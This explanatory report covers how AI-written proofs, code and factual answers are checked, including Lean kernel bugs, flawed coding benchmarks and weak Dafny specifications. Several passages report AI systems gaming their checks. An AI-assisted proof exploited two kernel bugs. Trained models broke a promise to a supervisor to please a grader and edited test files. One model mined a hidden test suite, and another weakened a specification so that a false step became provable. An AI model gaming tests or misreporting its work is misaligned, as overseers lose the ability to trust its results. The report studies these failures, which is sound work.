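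Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper containing the proof, which exists only as 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Lean's kernel makes it possible to accept the theorem without reading the code, provided that several other conditions are met.

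### When the formal statement is not the intended one

Like any proof checker, the kernel can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

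Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because a file can include a statement without a proof. The correct version requires a, b and c to be positive.

This mistake would do little harm, since an AI system asked to prove the statement would fail. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the condition on n were accidentally "n ≥ 3 and n < 3", no number would satisfy it, and the kernel would accept a proof of a line or two.

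Lean's conventions can also hide a mistake. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, consider a text that defines a number as the smallest n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. An AI translator that uses this function can therefore prove theorems about 0, even though the original definition describes no number.

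The amount a person must read to rule out such mistakes varies widely. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is already in Mathlib, where experts have checked its wording. For the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, Buzzard found that the formal statement alone relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. If the code described one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and therefore impossible to prove. But this argument doesn't rule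 out a definition that is too broad, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

### Papers released with Lean code

In OpenAI's October release, 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. It released the code to accompany the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formal proofs were unfinished at the time.

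For many of the other results, nobody had run all the necessary checks by mid-November, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures. Three papers, none with Lean code, have been retracted over a sign error. This is consistent with Lean catching such errors, but three retractions, possibly with a single cause, are too few to compare papers with and without Lean code.

In spring 2026 a group at Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Hales lists this among the year's milestones, but Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the results and rejected the claim. For one book, the group reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. The group had relied mainly on other AI models to judge whether the translations were faithful.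 Lean's kernel had checked the proofs, but that check could not detect whether the statements differed from those in the books.

### Added axioms, unfinished proofs and skipped checks

A Lean file can also build without errors even when the kernel has not checked a complete proof. Sonny shows this with six small files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

| Flaw in the file | What exposes it |
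|---|---|
| A placeholder stands in for the proof | A warning, and the list of axioms |
| The author has added 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | The list of axioms |
| The author has switched off the kernel's check | Running the stored proof through the kernel again |
| The plus sign stands for a different operation | Reading the definitions |
| The numbers belong to a system with only one number | Reading the statement |
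| The definition of "prime" includes 1 | Reading the definition |

The last three files pass every automatic check, including one by a separately written kernel. Their theorems are true, given what the symbols mean in those files. For example, 2 + 2 = 5 is true in a system with only one number.

Most mathematics in Lean uses up to three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice. A proof that depends on any other axiom needs an explanation. Someone other than the author also has to compile the code, which can be difficult for long proofs. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the work until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

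The program Comparator reduces how much people have to read. The slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* explain that it starts from a *challenge*, a Lean file with gaps for the answers. A simple challenge might ask for a number and a proof that it is greater than 37. A solution could fill the gaps with 38 and a proof that 37 < 38. Comparator can confirm that a theorem somewhere in millions of lines of code is exactly the one in the challenge, so a mathematician needs to read only the challenge and the definitions it uses.

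### A false proof that two kernels accepted

All of these checks assume that the kernel is sound, but in July 2026 it was not. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof had no placeholders, and Lean's official kernel accepted it.

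De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Lean's ordinary front end makes this check, so only code that sent the definition directly to the kernel could exploit the error. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel could have accepted a proof of any statement. The developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

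The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another language, Rust. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed only days before. The proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

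A second kernel gives strong protection against accidental errors, because an accidental error is unlikely to hit a different bug in each kernel. It gives less protection against a system that keeps searching until both kernels accept its proof. Reinforcement learning encourages this kind of search. If a model earns a reward whenever Lean accepts a proof, kernel acceptance is the error signal, and training reinforces exploiting a bug as much as finding a valid argument. Max and Thomas, in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, point out that Lean was not originally designed to keep out malicious agents. They have bet $256 on whether an AI-written proof that exploits a flaw in Lean will get past Comparator.

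The kernels' independence also matters. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied that part of the design. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the official kernel. He found several, all of which Nanoda would have caught, and the developers fixed them.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

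In October, Lean began to ship with four additional kernels, including nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean itself with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction can't have a model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one.

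This proof rules out programming mistakes like the one in July, but it assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. Lean's official kernel also checked the proof, so a remaining bug in that kernel could, in principle, have caused it to accept an invalid proof.

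A correct kernel could still give a wrong answer if the compiler that turns it into a running program had a bug. The fourth kernel, con-ron, addresses this risk. It is a Rust version of con-leche, with a proof that it follows the same checking procedure. A false proof that used a compiler bug to pass con-leche would probably fail in con-ron, because the two kernels use different compilers. Users can now run all these kernels on a project with one command.

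Extra checking can be fast. Con-leche checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds, executing about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. But De Moura warns that the current method won't handle the largest planned libraries, which would have over a billion lines.

### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has gone through all of these checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the proof, that the proof met the four criteria in Buzzard's post.

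1. The statement is the one in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the Mathlib version in a separate challenge file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. The proof is valid. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers all accepted it.

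In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) gives more detail on one set of these checks, which he ran with the help of Claude Code. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, because a small change to the definition of the zeta function could have altered the meaning of the theorem. Nanoda took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

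The theorem could still be wrong in three ways, all unlikely. Mathlib's definition could contain a mistake that number theorists have overlooked, several kernels written in different programming languages could share a flaw, or the axioms could be inconsistent. Inconsistent axioms would also undermine much of ordinary mathematics.

### Whether a checked proof vouches for the prose

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes result as a 166-page paper and as Lean code. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) summarises the result as showing that the equations can sometimes "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. OpenAI's version of the problem includes an external force on the fluid.

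Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but they object to treating it as a check on the paper. When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it usually revises its attempt until the kernel accepts a proof of the theorem. If the written argument has a mistake, the easiest way to succeed is to replace that argument with a different one.

They demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. This is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of the correct value, 1. When they asked it to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A user who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

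They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives by using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Both arguments break the functions into waves of different frequencies and add up the contributions. For a wave of frequency k, the operation in question multiplies the size by at most about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ. Having m + 4 derivatives of the input under control divides it by |k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Each contribution is therefore at most about

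|k| × |k|ᵐ / |k|ᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/|k|³.

In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³, or 1/r², which is finite. Four extra derivatives are therefore enough, and the paper's stronger estimate looks correct. The Lean proof uses a fifth, which makes the contributions fall as 1/|k|⁴. Since the functions have derivatives of every order, the weaker estimate was enough for the final theorem.

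The second mismatch is larger. To control a term that involves the fluid's pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound from the one in the paper, by a different route. Bastounis and colleagues describe the two bounds as hard to compare, but they don't claim that either passage of the paper is wrong. A person still has to check both passages, because the kernel has checked other arguments in their place.

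There is also a proof that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether a faithful translation exists. It uses definitions like "the smallest n for which this equation has no solution", where no program can always determine whether such a number exists. Like the diagonal argument about hallucination, this is a worst-case result about specially built examples. It rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but a mathematician may still be able to check the translation of a particular paper.

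Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, a response on his Spanish-language science blog, finds the mismatches unsurprising. He is sure that AI wrote the paper from the finished Lean proof, and he noticed gaps in the paper's explanation. He thinks the Lean code is what needs to be validated. If he is right that the proof came first, the paper is a summary of it rather than its source. But Bastounis and colleagues note that a translation from Lean into prose can also be unfaithful, so the paper would need checking in either case.

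Villatoro also argues, wrongly, that the theorem itself remains uncertain because a conceptual mistake in any of the 423,500 lines of code could destroy the proof. An intermediate lemma that differs from what its author intended is still proved, and the kernel accepts only conclusions that follow from it. Such a mistake can affect what the theorem means only through the final statement and the definitions it uses, which are a small part of the code.

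Authors can reduce the gap between code and prose by formalising a paper in pieces. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how Taylor and his colleagues use AI to check their own research. A paper of over 100 pages on differential equations typically has five or six largely separate parts, and a mistake in one can ruin the whole. Taylor uses formal proofs as checkpoints. If people compare each main lemma in the paper with its Lean statement, the certificate covers those lemmas as well as the final theorem, although the written arguments between them may still contain mistakes. About ten hours of Lean classes were enough for Taylor to check that AI had formalised his papers correctly.

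### Whether accepting a checked proof is an appeal to authority

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that the proof assistant Lean has verified, but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he argues that mathematicians come to know a theorem by trying to doubt it. They look for counterexamples, raise objections and correct their mental picture until no doubt remains. A proof assistant automates the sceptic's questioning of every step, but it doesn't change what the mathematician understands. Friedman therefore says he won't know that OpenAI's 722 results are true until he has studied them himself. He also objects to calling problems solved on the day a company releases its answers, before other mathematicians can examine them.

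He is right that most people who accept the Riemann hypothesis today rely on others. They have not compiled the code, and few could judge Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. But mathematicians have long relied on others too, since few have worked through every theorem they cite. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the kernel's check, as dozens of people did within a day of Alpöge's release, whereas a referee's approval of a long paper depends on one person's attention and nobody can repeat it exactly.

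Friedman's objection is stronger when applied to understanding than to truth. Bastounis and colleagues point out that mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely for the new methods it might contain, and no one is likely to learn those methods from 17 million lines of Lean. At Axiom, human mathematicians write an explanation once the system has found a formal proof.

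## What passing tests and proving programs show about AI-written software

A program is as precisely defined as a theorem, so a computer can check proofs about it too. Most developers rely on tests instead. A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A collection of tests is called a *test suite*, and the number of tests that fail is an error signal. Coding agents often revise their work until no tests fail, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks often uses the test results as the reward.

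### A sorting function that passes its tests

Suppose a developer asks for a function that puts a list of numbers in ascending order, and a model writes this in Python:

```
def sort_numbers(items):
    return sorted(set(items))
```

The function passes tests on [3, 1, 2], [10, −4, 7], [5] and the empty list. But `set` removes repeated values, so [2, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 2].

If a test's expected result is correct, failing the test proves that the program has a bug, but passing it proves only that the program is right on that input. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

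Random tests can support a statistical claim, but only about inputs like those in the tests. If a tester draws lists of ten numbers at random from 1 to 1,000,000, only about one list in 22,000 contains a repeat, so the faulty function would have a 96% chance of passing 1,000 such tests. The tester could then correctly say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such lists is below 0.3%. But a teacher who used the function to sort 30 whole-number exam marks out of 10 would get a wrong answer every time, because with only 11 possible marks, some must repeat.

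### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

When developers use tests to grade models, mistakes in the tests distort the grades. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a description and the code as it stood before the fix. To pass, the model's change must satisfy the hidden tests that came with the original fix, without breaking anything that worked before.

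OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. The first is that many tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
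|---|---|
| Tests insist on particular details of the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the original change fixed three problems and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

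The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3. Even so, with about 82 flawed problems out of 500, a model that couldn't infer the hidden requirements could score at most about 84%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

The second reason is that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem in the benchmark. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

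Bad tests lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it, so a score of 80.9% could be too low or too high. The research group Epoch AI still runs the benchmark but labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Grading by whether a maintainer would accept the change

Code can also pass good tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's change into the project. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

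The maintainers decide which requirements are *blockers*, meaning they would refuse a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets, including readability and style.

Some of the grading methods address the faults OpenAI found. A language model adapts the tests to the names an agent chose, so a correct fix with a different function name can pass. The agent must also write its own tests, which must fail on the original code, because a test that passes before the fix can't be detecting the bug. Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted and a valid alternative rejected.

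One task asks for a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so no test of it could detect the difference. The maintainer made this a blocker because if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another.

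Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers, many of which cover requirements not stated in the prompt. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent has to fix both.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
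| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5's top score of 45.5% means that at least that share of its solutions clear every blocker, since no solution can score above 100%. It doesn't give the exact share that maintainers would merge. Criteria stand in for the judgment of a maintainer reading each solution, and a language model applies some of them.

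A code change can be wrong even after a project merges it. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the one the project merged. Reviewers often found edge cases that the merged versions missed, and one audit found a security hole.

Cognition has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents. It keeps the tasks private so they stay out of training data, which means outsiders can't repeat an audit like OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the previous version "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues describe their main accuracy figure in two ways, as 81% fewer wrong solutions accepted than on SWE-bench Pro, a rival benchmark, and as 81% fewer grading errors of all kinds than on other leading benchmarks.

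### How training on a test weakens it

Suppose a model solves half of its tasks, and 2% of its wrong solutions pass the tests. The tests then pass 51% of its solutions, and 98% of those are correct. Now suppose that training rewards passing, and the model learns tricks that make 30% of its wrong solutions pass. The pass rate rises to 65%, but the model still solves only half of its tasks, and the share of passing solutions that are correct falls to 77%. Balaji's best-of-32 experiment showed a similar effect from selection alone.

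In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined whether reinforcement learning makes models aim to please the grader. They used four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training. A model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intend as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers had to make the two aims conflict.

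One experiment used two copies of an early version and two of a late one, all trained on invented documents such as memos and news articles. For each version, one copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task.

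| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards completion changed little. Telling it that the grader rewards honesty made it keep the promise most of the time. A developer who gave this model a recognisable honesty test could get a good result that didn't carry over to ordinary tasks.

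The researchers found the same trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly than earlier ones when it conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership. Behaviour changed much less between versions when the conflict was between users and leadership.

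Models trained directly on tests gave a clearer result. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for code that passed its tests, and the model had learned to edit the test files. When Højmark and colleagues reversed the grader's supposed preference on one point of style, the trained model's choices shifted by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before the training. The same kind of training raised the shift from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

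The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The results are still a reason to judge a model by tests not used in its training. Hiding those tests helps, but Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the testing organisation METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

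### Specifying and proving a sorting program

A proof can cover every input if someone first states what the program should do. A *precondition* describes the inputs the program must handle, and a *postcondition* describes what must be true of the output. For sorting, the precondition could be that the input is a finite list of whole numbers. The obvious postcondition is that the output is in ascending order, but a program that always returns an empty list would meet it.

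| Postcondition | A wrong program that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Always returns an empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | Returns the right number of zeros |
| It is in order and contains the same values as the input | Removes repeats |
| It is in order and contains each value as often as the input does | None |

Even the last postcondition doesn't require the program to be fast. A program that tries every arrangement of the input until it finds one in order would satisfy it, but 20 different numbers have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements to try.

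Insertion sort is a simple method that a person can prove correct. It starts with an empty result and takes the input numbers one at a time, placing each just before the first larger number in the result, or at the end if there isn't one.

Most of the proof is finding a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here the invariant is that after k passes, the result contains exactly the first k numbers of the input, including repeats, in ascending order.

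1. Before the first pass, k is 0 and the result is empty, so the invariant holds.
2. If it holds before a pass, it holds afterwards. Everything before the new number is no larger than it and everything after is larger, so the result is still in order, and it has gained exactly the number just taken from the input.
3. When the input runs out, k equals its length, and the invariant becomes the postcondition.

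For the input [2, 1, 2], the result grows from [2] to [1, 2] to [1, 2, 2]. If the program skipped repeats, the third pass would leave [1, 2], which is missing one of the first three numbers. Step 2 of the proof would then fail, exposing the bug that the four tests missed.

The proof must also show that the program finishes. Otherwise a program that runs for ever would count as correct, because it never returns a wrong answer. Here each pass through the loop leaves one fewer number to process, so the loop must end.

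In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, programmers write these conditions next to the code and an automatic solver checks each step. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, as Leonardo de Moura told Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, so it can do a similar job. With either language, the guarantee depends on the soundness of the checker, as it did for mathematics.

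### What Rice's theorem rules out

If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. This result is Rice's theorem, published in 1953.

For example, no checker can always tell whether a program sorts correctly. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P, ignores its result, and then sorts its own input properly. The new program sorts correctly exactly when P finishes. If a checker always worked, we could therefore use it to find out whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

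The theorem applies only to a checker that must give a correct answer about every program. It doesn't prevent a proof about one program, such as the proof for insertion sort. A practical verifier can also return "unknown", or rely on a programmer to supply the loop invariants.

### What automatic verifiers can prove

SV-COMP is an annual competition for tools that try to verify programs automatically. In *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, Beyer and Strejček (2026) describe the 2026 competition, which included 36,402 tasks with programs in C. In each task, a verifier has 15 minutes of processor time to determine whether a program has a general property, such as always finishing, never using invalid memory or never producing a number too large to store.

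A correct proof earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. Finding a real bug earns 1 point and a false alarm loses 16. Either answer gains points on average only if it is more than 94% likely to be right. The table gives scores for three of the tools. The software systems category includes Linux device drivers and common command-line programs.

| Tool | All C tasks (maximum 60,609) | Software systems (maximum 7,140) |
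|---|---|---|
| CPAchecker | 27,979 (46%) | 1,496 (21%) |
| ESBMC-kind | 23,964 (40%) | 14 (0.2%) |
| Mopsa | 22,079 (36%) | 2,746 (38%) |

These percentages are shares of the maximum score, not of tasks solved, because wrong answers lose points and some tasks count more than others. They show that results on the whole collection are a poor guide to how a tool will do on real software.

For many tasks, a claimed proof earns points only if a separate program confirms the evidence behind it. But several categories, including memory safety and programs with arrays, have no supported format for such evidence. In those categories, a tool gets the points if its answer matches the expected one, even without a valid proof.

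The properties are also very general. A sorting program that always returns an empty list can finish every time and never misuse memory.

### "Verified" code with almost nothing to prove

Language models can write the specification, the code and the proof, but the resulting "verified" label may mean very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a method from Li et al. (2025) in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. The reproduction used Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems.

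| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepted the code | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted code with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted code with a postcondition that refers to a separately defined specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, almost 95% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Neither did the example in the prompt, which instead listed expected results that Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. Dafny still proved some things about these programs, such as that they finish, but not that their answers were right. The 1.9% figure is harder to interpret, because a postcondition can be useful without referring to a separate specification.

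Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which accepts code only if a postcondition refers to the specification. Of the programs that passed, 11.5% on one set of problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. A weak specification is one possible cause. For example, if the postcondition for "find the largest number" requires only that the result is at least zero, a program can return 0 for [5, 3, 7] and pass. A faulty test or translation could also cause a failure, and the researchers did not separate these causes.

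The second set of problems came from *VeriContest* (2026), a collection of 1,006 competitive-programming problems with expert-checked specifications. It is more demanding than earlier Dafny benchmarks, whose programs average about 19 lines according to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026). On its 687 LeetCode problems, the system succeeded from start to finish in 7.8% of attempts. The published figures are 5.5% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, but the systems had different numbers of attempts and chances to correct mistakes. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates are probably out of date.

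### The 16 fixes to the Claude Agent SDK

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported that he had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. The model described the code in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+, a language for specifying systems with many parts running at once. A couple of short prompts led to 16 changes that fixed bugs. Some of the bugs were *race conditions*, which are errors that depend on which of two operations happens first.

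In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs are real but explain why the exercise doesn't show that the code is correct. The Lean version is Claude's interpretation of the original program. If that version leaves out what happens after an error, a proof about it doesn't cover that case.

In one example, researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ description of Etcd, a widely used database. Etcd relies on a method called Raft, and Claude returned essentially the description in the original Raft paper. Claude's description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such descriptions from leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real program.

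The Lean version of a program can help find bugs even if it contains mistakes. If a mistake suggests a bug that doesn't exist, a developer can discover this by running the real program, but if it hides a real bug, nothing prompts anyone to look. The 16 fixes are therefore good evidence that 16 bugs existed, but they don't show how many remain.

### Whether specifications are now the bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Before verifying a queue that several programs share, for example, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, and what happens if memory runs out. They point out that experts worked for years on the specification of seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of C with a proof that it meets that specification for every input.

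They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, so they have a commercial reason to say that customers need expert help with specifications. But their main argument doesn't depend on their word, because Vempaty and colleagues found the same gap between what is proved and what is intended, as did the mathematicians who found textbook theorems mistranslated into Lean. The claim that proofs have become easy to produce is less certain, because the low scores on VeriContest don't show whether the specification, code or proof was the usual obstacle.

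Models can also write specifications, but training can push them towards weak ones. A model rewarded for successful proofs can earn the reward by making the statement easier to prove. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a model had to formalise a deliberately wrong step, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model made x a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false step became provable. In another study they cite, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faults in model-written specifications.

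Models are more useful if people also test the specification. *VeriContest* includes a method that turns a postcondition into a program and runs it on outputs already known to be right or wrong. For sorting, the postcondition "the output is in ascending order" is too weak, because it would accept the empty list as an answer for [3, 1, 2]. To test a formal description of existing code, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the description and the code on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. A developer could also ask a second model for the most trivial program that meets the specification. FrontierCode tests its criteria in a similar way, by trying to get bad solutions past them.

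These tests can miss the same cases as tests of the code. If no example list contains a repeated number, the tests won't reveal that the specification fails to cover repeats. A model that misinterprets the request could also make the same mistake in the specification, the code and the tests. Sometimes only the user knows which behaviour is right. A teacher sorting marks needs to keep repeats, while someone sorting a mailing list may want to remove them.

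## How factual answers are checked in use

Most questions that people ask a language model are about the world, and no specification determines the correct answers. A proof kernel cannot check, for example, a model's claim that a court sided with the tenant in a particular case from 1994. Someone has to compare the answer with a reference, and each of the common checks uses a different reference.

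| Check | Reference | A false answer that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with citations | A document | The document is wrong or out of date |
| Repeated sampling | More answers from the same model | The model makes the same mistake every time |
| Model grader | Another model's judgment | Both models learned the same myth |
| Correctness predictor | A record of past right and wrong answers | The question is unlike any in the record |
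| Human review | A person's knowledge and research | The reviewer makes the same mistake or reads too quickly |

### Looking up the sources

A system that uses *retrieval* searches for documents before it answers and cites the ones it relied on. To check a citation, someone has to confirm that the source exists, supports the claim, and applies to the question.

The first and easiest step is to check that a cited source exists, but people skip it. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it answered yes. A search of a legal database would have shown that the decisions didn't exist. Courts have since caught other lawyers doing the same, but the known cases don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI or how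 many false citations went unnoticed.

A controlled test measured how often a model catches errors, though only artificial ones. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, used 95 machine-written arguments from 15 fields, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5, with web search, caught 18 of the 20 invented citations when it read each argument as a whole, and all 20 when it checked the arguments step by step. By the calculation for a clean test pass, 20 out of 20 is still compatible with missing up to 14% of such citations. Both methods caught 13 of the 14 cases in which the theorem was real but didn't apply.

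Access to sources also does not correct mistakes in reasoning. In Saldivar and Slivinski's main experiment, the answering model had instructions to search the web when unsure, but it still got 30 of 185 expert-level questions (16%) wrong.

### Asking the same question again

Repeated sampling generates several answers to the same question and accepts the answer if they agree. It needs no documents or second model. How much it helps depends on how the model's mistakes are distributed.

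Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten alternatives, with a 2% chance each. Two attempts agree on the right answer 0.8² = 64% of the time, and on the same wrong answer 10 × 0.02² = 0.4% of the time. When they agree, the answer is right in 99.4% of cases.

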